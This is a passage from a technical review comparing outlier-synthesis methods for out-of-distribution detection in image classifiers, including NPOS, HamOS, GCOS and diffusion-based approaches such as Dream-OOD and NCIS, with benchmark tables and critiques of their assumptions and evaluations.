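Scaling the features does not solve the problem on VOS's own benchmark. When Lee, Park and Kang computed a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features just before the last layer of the VOC detector, average AUROC was 58.5%, compared with about 57% for the ordinary version. Computing the distance at the last stage of the detector's backbone, the general-purpose part that processes the whole image, raised AUROC to 74.2%. Ranking each box only against ID boxes of similar size and position relative to the image border raised it to 93.0%. They argue that the later layers handle only the known classes, so training does not encourage those layers to preserve what distinguishes an unknown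 object. VOS samples its outliers from the features of these later layers.

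## Experiments with outliers sampled without a Gaussian model

NPOS (Tao and colleagues) replaces the fitted Gaussians of VOS with nearest-neighbour distances. It also uses a different classification loss, so comparing the full methods does not show how much the new outliers contribute.

### The target distribution

The derivation starts from an estimate $\hat p$ of the ID density over features. The ideal outliers follow

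$$q(v)=\frac{\mathbf 1[\hat p(v)\le\beta]\;\hat p(v)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int\mathbf 1[\hat p(v)\le\beta]\;\hat p(v)\,dv$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the ID density restricted to the region outside the level set and rescaled to a total probability of one. The constant $Z$ is the ID probability in that region, which is 5% by the definition of $\beta$. The ideal outliers are therefore distributed like the least typical 5% of ID data.

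An ideal classifier trained on such outliers outputs $p/(p+q)$. This is 1 where the density is above $\beta$, because $q$ is zero there, and 1/21 everywhere else, because $q=20p$. The classifier finds the level set exactly but gives the same value to every point outside it, near or far. In the one-dimensional example with ID data from $N(0,1)$, this two-valued score has an AUROC of 0.73 against $N(2,1)$, compared with 0.86 for the density itself. Any finer ranking must come from how a real network extrapolates.

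Rejection sampling produces outliers with this distribution in three steps:

1. Pick a training example $x_i$ at random.
2. Draw a candidate $v$ from $N(h(x_i),\sigma^2I)$, which means adding independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each feature.
3. Keep $v$ if $\hat p(v)<\beta$, and discard it otherwise.

Steps 1 and 2 together draw from a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump around every training example. A sum of many bumps can take almost any shape, so using Gaussian noise does not assume that the features of a class are Gaussian. Step 3 gives the correct distribution because $q$ is proportional to $\hat p$ wherever $q$ is not zero, but it discards 95% of the candidates.

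### The sampler in practice

NPOS avoids this effort by starting from examples that already lie near the edge. As in VOS, each class has a queue of recent feature vectors. NPOS scales them to length one and measures each vector's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same class. The $m$ vectors with the largest distances become the boundary samples. NPOS then draws many noisy candidates around each boundary sample (1,000 in the main experiments) and keeps the one farthest from its $k$-th nearest neighbour.

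Suppose a class has five stored vectors, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1), D = (1, 1) and E = (3, 1), and that $k=2$. (The example leaves out the scaling to length one.) The distance to the second nearest neighbour is 1 for A, B, C and D. For E it is 2.24, the distance to B, so E is the boundary sample. Three noisy candidates around E might be:

| Candidate | Distance to nearest vector | Distance to second nearest vector |
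|---|---|---|
| (3.4, 1.3) | 0.50 | 2.42 |
| (2.5, 0.8) | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| (3.1, 0.4) | 0.61 | 2.14 |

NPOS keeps (3.4, 1.3), which is on the far side of E from the other vectors. With $k=1$ it would have kept (3.1, 0.4) instead. E is still a training example of its class, so the network has to accept E and reject a point half a unit away from it.

The shortcut no longer uses $\beta$, and its settings differ considerably from the ideal. When Tao and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR, they used 200 of the 600 vectors in each queue as boundary samples, so the boundary was a third of the class instead of 5%.

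They also used $k=300$, half the queue, which makes the neighbour distance a poor measure of local density. Suppose 400 of the 600 vectors form one tight cluster and the other 200 form another, 10 units away. Every vector in the smaller cluster then has its 300th neighbour in the larger one, about 10 units away, so all 200 boundary samples come from the smaller cluster, including its centre. A point in the empty space halfway between the clusters is only about 5 units from its 300th neighbour, so the gap counts as denser than the smaller cluster. With these settings, NPOS works as intended only if each class forms roughly one cluster.

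### The two losses

The outlier loss is the one from VOS with the sign reversed, so that a high output of the small network $\phi$ now means "in-distribution":

$$R_{\text{open}}=\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(v)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(h(x))})\big]$$

The loss on an outlier is 2.13 if $\phi(v)=2$ and 0.13 if $\phi(v)=-2$, and these values are swapped for an ID example. The corresponding network in VOS takes only the energy as input. Here $\phi$ takes the whole feature vector, so it can also use directions that do not affect the logits.

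The classification loss compares the features with one prototype vector $\mu_j$ per class. The logits are cosine similarities,

$$f_j(x)=\frac{h(x)\cdot\mu_j}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu_j\rVert}$$

and the loss is

$$R_{\text{closed}}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)/(\tau\lVert f(x)\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/(\tau\lVert f(x)\rVert)}}$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $\tau$ is a temperature and $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ is the length of the vector of logits. This pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its class, which makes the classes compact.

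In the main experiments, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They used CLIP's embedding of each class name as the prototype for that class. For networks trained from scratch, the prototype is a running average of the class's scaled feature vectors $z$, updated as $\mu_c\leftarrow0.95\,\mu_c+0.05\,z$ and then rescaled to length one.

Training minimises $R_{\text{closed}}+0.1\,R_{\text{open}}$. At test time NPOS drops $\phi$ and uses the largest softmax probability computed from $f_j(x)/\tau$. The outliers can therefore affect detection only through what the feature extractor has learned.

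### Separating the sampler from the loss

On ImageNet-100, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.76%, compared with 19.16% for VOS. Tao and colleagues also ran VOS's sampler with the NPOS losses, and NPOS's sampler with ordinary cross-entropy as the classification loss. One of their ablations supplies another useful comparison. In a run of 20 epochs (passes over the training data), they set the outlier loss to start at epoch 20, so it presumably never took effect. Together these runs give the following average FPR95 values:

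| Training outliers | Ordinary cross-entropy | Prototype loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.87% | 32.68% |
| VOS sampler | 19.16% | 15.08% |
| NPOS sampler | 17.94% | 5.76% |

With ordinary cross-entropy, the NPOS sampler was better than VOS by only 1.22 points, and this difference is not due to sampling alone because VOS used its own outlier loss and score. With the prototype loss, where the two methods differed only in their sampler, the gap was 9.32 points. Most of NPOS's advantage therefore appears only when its outliers are combined with compact classes. AUROC shows the same pattern, with 95.69% for VOS and 95.75% for NPOS under cross-entropy, and 96.77% and 98.74% under the prototype loss.

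The outliers mattered, since FPR95 was 32.68% with the prototype loss alone. But a good post-hoc score could achieve much of the same improvement. With the nearest-neighbour score on an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP, FPR95 was 17.91%, practically the same as with the NPOS sampler and cross-entropy.

The 5.76% figure is also favourable to NPOS. Over five training runs, NPOS averaged 7.43%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and VOS averaged 18.26%. In the ablations of queue size, number of candidates, temperature and starting epoch, the setting used for the headline result was always the best. These ablations used the OOD test data, so the chosen settings may work better on those datasets than on others.

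One setting had a surprisingly large effect:

| Candidates per boundary sample | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 19.26% | 10.75% | 5.76% | 8.72% | 10.59% |

With 600 candidates, NPOS did worse than the VOS sampler with the same losses. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the longest of 1,000 random noise vectors is less than 1% longer than the longest of 600, so the outliers' distance from the ID data can hardly explain a difference of 13 points. The variation between the five repeated runs can hardly explain it either. Tao and colleagues call the method insensitive to the number of boundary samples per class, but the results ranged from 6.12% to 10.63% for 100 to 400 samples.

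On ImageNet-1K with the prototype loss, the two samplers had almost the same AUROC, 91.19% for the VOS sampler and 91.22% for NPOS. NPOS had the better average FPR95, 37.93% against 41.32%. It was about 12 points better on pictures of plants and 15 points better on textures, but about 7 points worse on each of two collections of scenes. CLIP without fine-tuning already reached an AUROC of 90.62%.

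CLIP's training data, captioned images from the web, may also have included many of the "unknown" plants and scenes. The experiments with networks trained from scratch avoid this problem. In these, average AUROC rose from 94.1% with VOS to 95.2% with NPOS on CIFAR-10, from 79.0% to 89.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.7% to 93.9% on ImageNet-100. These comparisons again change both the sampler and the classification loss. They also do not test near-OOD detection, because the OOD images are house numbers, textures and scenes for CIFAR, and plants, textures and scenes for ImageNet.

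NPOS had little effect on classification accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 after fine-tuning was 94.76%, compared with 94.64% for ordinary training, and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images changed by less than half a percentage point. Training took 30.8 minutes, compared with 30.0 for VOS.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide another check on the role of the classification loss. They fine-tuned ResNets with VOS, NPOS and CIDER, a method that also pulls features towards class prototypes but uses no outliers. Their average AUROC values, again mostly against far-OOD data, were:

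| ID data | VOS | CIDER (no outliers) | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | 87.9% | 84.9% | 83.5% |

NPOS was slightly better than CIDER on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on the other two datasets. On ImageNet-1K it was 4.5 points worse than VOS, which it was meant to improve on by dropping the Gaussian assumption. NPOS's large advantage over VOS on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come mainly from compact features.

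### What NPOS still assumes

NPOS does not fix the shape of the ID density, but it relies on several other assumptions:

- **Distances between features are meaningful.** As with the nearest-neighbour score, an unknown class has to lie far from the known ones, or at least in a direction that the outliers teach the network to reject.
- **The classes are already compact.** The results with cross-entropy show how much NPOS depends on this.
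- **The neighbour count suits the data.** In the CLIP experiments, values of $k$ from 100 to 500 gave similar results, but large values blur the structure within a class.
- **The noise has a suitable size.** It determines whether the outliers actually lie near the boundary samples.

As with the samples that VOS draws, the typical length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions $d$. It is $\sigma\sqrt d$ for a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Tao and colleagues used a variance of 0.1 when training from scratch, so $\sigma$ is 0.316. ResNet-18 and the version of CLIP in the main experiments both produce vectors of 512 numbers, for which this variance gives

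$$0.316\times\sqrt{512}\approx7.2$$

If the boundary sample has length one, the noise is seven times as long as the vector it perturbs. The outlier is then about 7.2 away from every ID vector, while ID vectors are at most 2 apart from each other. Scaling the outlier back to length one does not bring it close to the boundary sample, because the angle between them is typically about 82 degrees. Choosing the candidate with the largest neighbour distance would then mostly select the longest noise, regardless of the boundary sample.

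The outliers would be closer to the boundary samples if NPOS added the noise to unscaled features, as the formula in the paper suggests. But the feature vector would need a length of about 72 for the noise to be only a tenth as long.

This calculation also casts doubt on Tao and colleagues' suggestion that large noise worsens detection by making outliers overlap with the ID data. They tested variances from 0.01 to 10 and found that detection changed little at moderate values but got worse at very large ones. In 512 dimensions, a variance of 10 gives noise with a length of about 72, so the outliers are extremely unlikely to land among ID vectors, which have length one. A more plausible explanation is that such outliers are too easy to recognise. Outliers far from the boundary can still be of some use, as Du and colleagues' test with plain Gaussian noise showed.

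Like VOS, NPOS can place an outlier for one class among the examples of another, because it measures neighbour distances within a class. When Tao and colleagues measured distances across all classes instead, FPR95 rose slightly, from 5.76% to 7.99%, so overlap between classes was probably not a serious problem in this experiment.

### Other places to put the outliers

Later methods also avoid sampling from class Gaussians, but they put their outliers in different places.

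Li and Zhang's method, HamOS, starts between classes. It represents each image by a vector of length one, so all vectors lie on a sphere. For each class it finds the four nearest other classes and starts a chain of outliers at the midpoint between the class and each neighbour. It measures how far a point $z$ lies from classes $u$ and $v$ by averaging two neighbour distances:

$$P(z)=\tfrac12\big(\lVert z-z_{u(k)}\rVert+\lVert z-z_{v(k)}\rVert\big)$$

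Here $z_{u(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest vector of class $u$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling algorithm, treats $z$ as the position of a moving particle with potential energy $-\log P(z)$. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for a few steps and usually accepts the new position. Each chain produces five positions this way. HamOS rejects a position if it appears, from a density estimate, to belong to an ID class much more clearly than the midpoint does.

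If the chains ran long enough, the density of outliers would be proportional to $P(z)$ and would increase with distance from the two classes. Li and Zhang stop the chains much earlier to get outliers at varied distances, so the outlier distribution also depends on the starting points and the step size.

With the published settings, however, the steps are long. On CIFAR, $z$ has 128 dimensions, so a standard normal push has a length of about 11.3, and one step of size 0.1 turns $z$ by about 65 degrees. The three steps between successive outliers add up to 194 degrees, which takes $z$ almost to the opposite side of the sphere. If the implementation follows these formulas, many of the outliers do not lie between the two classes.

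HamOS uses the CIDER loss, so comparing it with CIDER shows roughly how much the outliers synthesised by HamOS add. In Li and Zhang's experiments, HamOS raised average AUROC over CIDER from 95.8% to 97.1% on CIFAR-10, from 81.8% to 83.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.9% to 88.6% on ImageNet-1K. HamOS also trains an ordinary classification layer, which may account for part of the gain.

*BootOOD* places outliers between classes more directly, by mixing the features of two images from different classes:

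$$h_{\text{ood}}=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means end up at equal distances $r$ from the overall centre, with equal angles between them. A mixture of two class means is then closer to the centre. With $C$ classes, its distance is

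$$r\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\Big)}$$

For ten classes and $\lambda=\tfrac12$ this is $0.67r$. BootOOD therefore trains the network to give OOD inputs shorter feature vectors than ID inputs. An auxiliary network learns to assign the mixed vectors to four target distances below the usual ID distance, and a second loss term pulls them towards these targets. Another term penalises alignment with any class direction. After training, BootOOD discards the auxiliary network and uses an ordinary post-hoc score.

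The outliers thus lie inside the shell of ID features, where VOS places none. Placing them there assumes that near-OOD inputs resemble mixtures of known classes. This is plausible for a wolf if the known classes include huskies and foxes, but less so for an unknown animal with a feature that none of the known classes have.

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, a method known as GCOS, look for directions in which the features of a class hardly vary. They compute the principal components of each class, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. The leading components that account for 90% of the variance describe the class, and GCOS builds outliers from the remaining ones. Each outlier has the form

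$$v=\mu_c\pm\alpha u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the class mean and $u$ is a low-variance direction or an average of several.

Karzanov and Detyniecki set aside some ID images as calibration data and compute each image's Mahalanobis distance from its class. They choose the distance $\alpha$ so that the outlier's Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration distances. These percentiles are empirical, so they do not assume a Gaussian. The procedure is based on conformal p-values but lacks their guarantee, because the calibration images influence training.

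These outliers have about the same Mahalanobis distance as the least typical ID images but are otherwise very different. The classifier in the main experiments has 128 features, so if the features of a class were Gaussian, the 95th percentile of the distance would be about 12.5 standard deviations. A typical ID image reaches a large distance by deviating slightly in many directions, whereas a GCOS outlier deviates by 12.5 standard deviations in one direction and not at all in the others. Images from an unknown class need not differ from ID images in only one direction.

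(Anyone reimplementing these methods should check the signs. The outlier losses in the HamOS and GCOS papers both have the opposite sign to the one that the descriptions require. As written, the HamOS loss rewards uneven predictions on outliers, and the GCOS loss gives outliers lower energy than ID examples.)

Gong, Chen and colleagues use no specific outliers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*. Their method, POP, fixes the last layer's weights before training and adds a few weight vectors for imaginary extra classes. No training image belongs to these classes, so the network learns to keep ID features away from their weight vectors, and OOD inputs may end up closer to them. POP arranges the real classes according to a hierarchy of their meanings, information that the images do not contain. When random perpendicular weights replaced this arrangement, average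 AUROC fell from 96.1% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.0% to 74.4% on CIFAR-100.

### Results on near-OOD inputs

The papers on later methods do include near-OOD tests, with mixed results. Each row of the table compares two methods from the same paper, because networks and training differ between papers. SSB-hard, like NINCO, consists of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K.

| Method | ID data | OOD data | AUROC | Comparison |
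|---|---|---|---|---|
| BootOOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 92.4% | 91.5% (NECO) |
| BootOOD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 83.1% | 81.6% (largest logit) |
| BootOOD | ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | 84.2% | 82.4% (LogitNorm) |
| GCOS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.5% | 87.1% (VOS) |
| GCOS | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 76.5% (VOS) |
| POP | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.8% | 89.8% (nearest neighbour) |
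| POP | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 79.3% (largest logit) |
| POP | ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 78.1% | 80.0% (largest logit) |
| POP | ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 86.8% | 85.9% (softmax probability) |

NECO is a post-hoc score that also draws on neural collapse, and LogitNorm is a training method that normalises the logits. Li and Zhang report that HamOS performed best among the methods they tested on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, but that no method was clearly best for CIFAR-100.

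BootOOD's three gains depend on using a different score for each dataset: feature-vector length on CIFAR-10, prediction entropy on CIFAR-100 and maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-200. According to the paper, the scores were chosen using only ID validation data, but such data cannot show which score detects OOD inputs best. If BootOOD used entropy on every dataset, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be 88.3%, below the nearest-neighbour score's 90.7%.

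Feature length is the most direct test of BootOOD's idea, because the training is meant to make OOD features shorter. On CIFAR-100 this score had an AUROC of 43.1%, so OOD images had longer feature vectors than ID images more often than not. On ImageNet-200 it reached 74.8%, well below the other scores. Removing the losses that control feature length did reduce AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, so they seem to help in some way other than the intended one. (The paper's comparison with NPOS is unreliable, since it lists identical results for NPOS on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.)

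GCOS did better on four tasks that Karzanov and Detyniecki chose to represent near-OOD detection. They are handwritten digits in unfamiliar colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, industrial products with defects, and retinal images showing diseases other than the one the classifier grades. These are the AUROC values:

| Task | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 94.7% | 99.5% | 92.9% |
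| Dog breeds | 99.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Defective products | 80.4% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Retinal images | 70.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% |

On digits and dogs, the five-run mean for GCOS is below the VOS result, so these two tasks show no advantage for GCOS. The gains on defective products and retinal images are larger than the variation between runs, although Karzanov and Detyniecki do not give repeated runs for VOS. Ordinary training without outliers reached 94.9% on defective products, so much of the advantage over VOS there comes from VOS doing badly. The tasks also differ in the kind of shift they test. Only the dogs and retinal images involve new classes in the usual sense, while the other two tasks use familiar digits in new colours and familiar products with defects.

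Karzanov and Detyniecki also replaced the energy score with conformal p-values, calibrated on separate ID data after training. This restores control over false alarms, but detection became erratic. With the main version of GCOS, AUROC was 76.0% on coloured digits, 70.6% on defective products, 31.1% on retinal images and 2.4% on dog breeds. They suggest that the calibration sets for dogs and products were too small, which makes the p-values coarse. Coarse p-values produce many ties, which could push AUROC towards 50%, but an AUROC of 2.4% means the detector ranked almost every unfamiliar dog as more typical than the familiar ones.

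## Experiments with outlier images made by diffusion models

VOS and NPOS insert their outliers as feature vectors near the end of the network, so the earlier layers learn from them only indirectly. An outlier image passes through every layer, so it can also change what the early layers detect. People can look at the image and judge whether it shows a known class. The GANs used in early experiments were hard to train, and from 2023 several groups used diffusion models instead.

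### From noise to an outlier image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, and a network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. In a text-conditioned model, the network also receives vectors that a text encoder computes from the image's caption. To create a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step, using the vectors for a prompt such as "a photo of a hen". Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of the experiments below, learned from 5 billion captioned images in LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web.

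Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, point out that it is hard to write a prompt for a useful outlier without knowing what the outlier looks like. Their method, Dream-OOD, alters the vector that stands for a class name instead:

1. It trains an image encoder so that each image's features, scaled to length one, point in nearly the same direction as the text encoder's vector for the class name. The loss works like the prototype loss of NPOS, with the class-name vectors as fixed prototypes.
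2. It runs the NPOS sampler on these features to obtain an outlier vector.
3. It rescales this vector, puts it into the prompt in place of the class name, and lets Stable Diffusion generate a picture.

Du, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 outlier images per class and trained a ResNet-34 classifier with the VOS loss. More noise produced images that looked less like the class, and too much noise made them too easy to tell from ID images to be useful. (As with NPOS, the published noise setting looks too large. In the 768 dimensions of this text encoder, a variance of 0.03 makes the noise 4.8 times as long as the vector it perturbs. A standard deviation of 0.03 would make it 0.83 times as long, which fits the published pictures better.)

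With ImageNet-100 as ID data, Dream-OOD had an average AUROC of 92.0%, compared with 90.0% for VOS and 89.0% for NPOS. The nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary classifier was close, at 91.2%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where Dream-OOD reached 90.2%, compared with 79.5% for VOS and 85.9% for NPOS. Training on 300,000 real outlier images gave a better AUROC on CIFAR-100 than Dream-OOD (91.3%) but a worse FPR95 (54.3%, compared with 40.3% for Dream-OOD).

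Du, Sun and colleagues also tried simpler ways of altering the prompt:

| What replaced the class name | AUROC, ImageNet-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD's sampled vector | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Class-name vector plus Gaussian noise | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Class-name vector plus learned noise | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Point halfway between two class-name vectors | 90.8% | 87.1% |
| Names of other classes | 87.8% | 85.9% |

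For ImageNet-100, the other classes were the remaining 900 in ImageNet-1K. Training on generated images of these classes made detection slightly worse than using the energy score without any outliers, which had an AUROC of 89.5%. As with collected outliers, training on many unfamiliar classes was not enough to ensure better detection.

### Three other ways to place the outlier

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, object that a feature in a low-density region need not be near a decision boundary, where the classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. BOOD keeps Dream-OOD's encoder and classifies a feature $z$ by its similarity to the class-name vectors. It then moves the feature in the direction that increases the classification loss $\ell$ for its true class $y$:

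$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z),y)\big)$$

BOOD measures a feature's distance from the boundary by counting the steps until the prediction changes. It selects the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, pushes them across the boundary, takes two more steps and decodes the results into images.

But this boundary separates known classes from each other. A feature that has just crossed from dog to cat may correspond to something between the two or to an ordinary cat. Liao and colleagues warn that taking too many steps after the crossing may push the feature into another class. Like BootOOD, the method assumes that useful outliers lie between known classes.

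Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila raise a different objection to Dream-OOD in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Dream-OOD's encoder and Stable Diffusion are separate networks, so a vector that is unusual in the encoder's feature space may still make Stable Diffusion produce an ordinary image of the class. Their method, NCIS, uses the diffusion model itself to find a vector for each training image. It starts from the class-name vector and adjusts it for three iterations to improve the model's prediction of the noise in that image.

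NCIS then describes the region that these vectors occupy for each class, using a volume-preserving network. This is an invertible network that can bend space but not compress or expand it overall. Training makes some of the network's outputs as close to zero as possible for every ID vector. Because the network preserves volume, it can't do this by mapping everything to zero.

A two-dimensional example shows the purpose. Suppose the vectors of a class lie on the curve $(a,a^2)$, with $a$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. A Gaussian fitted to them has its mean at $(0,\tfrac13)$, which is not on the curve, so it assigns the highest density to a point that no ID image has. The map

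$$(a,b)\mapsto(a,\;b-a^2)$$

preserves area and flattens the curve into a straight line. NCIS fits a Gaussian after such a transformation and samples points of low density. A point slightly off the line, such as $(0.8,0.1)$, maps back to $(0.8,0.74)$, slightly off the original curve. The outliers thus depart from the class mainly in directions in which its members hardly vary, as in GCOS, but the directions can bend. NCIS does use a Gaussian, so its freedom from that assumption depends on how well the network straightens each class.

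GOOD, from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, leaves the class name in the prompt and steers the generator while it works. At each step, the diffusion model's noise prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ gives an estimate of the finished image,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

An ordinary classifier trained on the ID data computes either the energy of this estimate or the distance from the estimate's features to their $k$-th nearest ID neighbour. GOOD then changes the image slightly to increase this quantity. Large changes produce images that are easy to tell from ID data, and small ones may leave the image in-distribution, so Gao and colleagues combine images from 25 settings.

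### Results on the shared benchmark

All four methods were tested on the same ID data and almost the same OOD collections. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the OOD images are house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). With ImageNet-100, they are plants, textures and two collections of scenes. None of these main tests uses near-OOD data in OpenOOD's sense.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, ImageNet-100 | AUROC, ImageNet-100 |
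|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 80.2% | 77.1% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 79.5% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 85.9% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 90.2% | 38.8% | 92.0% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 92.4% |
| NCIS | 10.8% | 97.5% | 33.9% | 93.3% |
| GOOD | 19.5% | 94.7% | 17.7% | 96.3% |

BOOD and NCIS improved on Dream-OOD's FPR95 by about 30 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 3 to 5 points on ImageNet-100. One possible reason is image size. Stable Diffusion normally makes pictures 512 pixels wide, while CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, so the outliers have to shrink before the classifier sees them. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies individual pixels, and bilinear resizing averages adjacent ones. Doorenbos and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100 with 6,400 outliers:

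| Resizing of the outliers | Vectors | Sampling | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Dream-OOD | NPOS sampler | 48.8% |
| Bilinear | Dream-OOD | NPOS sampler | 33.5% |
| Bilinear | Dream-OOD | Gaussian | 29.5% |
| Bilinear | NCIS | Gaussian | 20.2% |
| Bilinear | NCIS | Volume-preserving network | 18.6% |
| Random choice of the two | NCIS | Volume-preserving network | 12.8% |

The two changes to resizing account for 21.1 of the 36 points gained. Obtaining the vectors from the diffusion model adds 9.3 points, and the volume-preserving network adds only 1.6. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors depend more on low-level image statistics than on what a picture shows.

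Results on the individual test collections support this conclusion. iSUN and Places365 both consist of scenes, and they were about equally hard for an ordinary classifier with the energy score, with an FPR95 of 73.6% and 82.1% respectively. After training with Dream-OOD's images, FPR95 was 1.1% on iSUN but 70.9% on Places365. The figures were 0.2% and 40.6% for BOOD, and 0.1% and 54.9% for GOOD. These classifiers may have learned to detect traces of image processing that the generated outliers share with iSUN, since a classifier that had learned to recognise scenes as unfamiliar would hardly show such a difference. NCIS did well on both collections, at 1.4% and 8.7%, perhaps because its random resizing makes such traces less reliable.

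GOOD's large lead on ImageNet-100 comes mostly from its score. With the energy score alone, its outliers gave an FPR95 of 30.8% and an AUROC of 92.8%, so it was 3 points better than NCIS on FPR95 but slightly worse on AUROC. Its own score mixes the rescaled energy $\hat E$ with the nearest-neighbour distance $D$:

$$G(x)=w\,D(x)+(1-w)\,\hat E(x),\qquad w=1-e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})}$$

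A higher $G$ means "more OOD". Here $a$ is a positive constant, and $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{ID}}$ are the distributions of neighbour distances in the test set and in held-out ID images. Computing $w$ therefore requires a whole batch of test inputs, including the OOD ones, so a detector that receives inputs one at a time cannot compute it. If OOD inputs are rare, $w$ is close to zero and the score is little more than the energy. The other methods in the table do not use information from the test batch.

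On CIFAR-100, GOOD did worse than BOOD and NCIS. GOOD's FPR95 was 25.7% with a generator that makes images 512 pixels wide, and it did better with one that makes them 128 pixels wide. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the information lost in shrinking the larger images.

### Editing ID images

The methods so far generate a whole picture from a prompt. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which instead starts from a real ID image and tries to remove what makes it ID. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, lists the things in the picture other than its main subject. For a photo of a panda, these might be bamboo, leaves, a railing and a tourist. An in-painting model, a diffusion model made for redrawing parts of an image, then redraws the picture with this list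 as its prompt. It starts from a partly noised version of the original, so the colours and layout largely survive.

SynOOD repeats this three times. After each attempt, an ordinary ImageNet classifier computes the energy of the result, and SynOOD adjusts the starting noise to raise that energy. In one example, vines replace the original image's hourglass against a similar blue background. In another, flowers replace lipsticks in the same setting.

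The edited images serve to fine-tune a CLIP-based detector called NegLabel, which compares an image with the names of the known classes, $Y$, and with a large set of other words, $Y^-$:

$$S(x)=\frac{\operatorname{sim}(x,Y)}{\operatorname{sim}(x,Y)+\operatorname{sim}(x,Y^-)}$$

Each "sim" is the sum of the image's CLIP similarities to the labels in that set. SynOOD uses the outlier images to train the vectors for some of the other words and an extra layer after CLIP's image encoder, but keeps the encoder itself fixed.

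With ImageNet-1K as ID data and the usual plants, scenes and textures as OOD data, average FPR95 fell from 25.4% for NegLabel to 14.3%, and AUROC rose from 94.2% to 97.0%. Much of the gain came from the scene dataset Places, where FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 12.1%. On SUN, another scene dataset, it stayed at about 20.5%. Images generated directly from the other words gave an average FPR95 of 21.9%, so the editing procedure improved detection.

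Li, Jiang and colleagues also tested near-OOD detection, with SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult OOD pictures:

| Method | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 75.5% | 94.3% |
| SynOOD | 77.6% | 96.2% |
| AugMix with ASH | 82.2% | 96.1% |

SynOOD improved both results by about 2 points, so the gap between near- and far-OOD data stayed at almost 19 points, even though the method targets images near the boundary. AugMix with ASH, which combines data augmentation with a post-hoc score that modifies the features, was 4.6 points better on near-OOD data without generating any outliers. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage of such detectors to training on all of ImageNet-1K, while SynOOD used a subset of 50,000 images.

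### Outlier images from the training data alone

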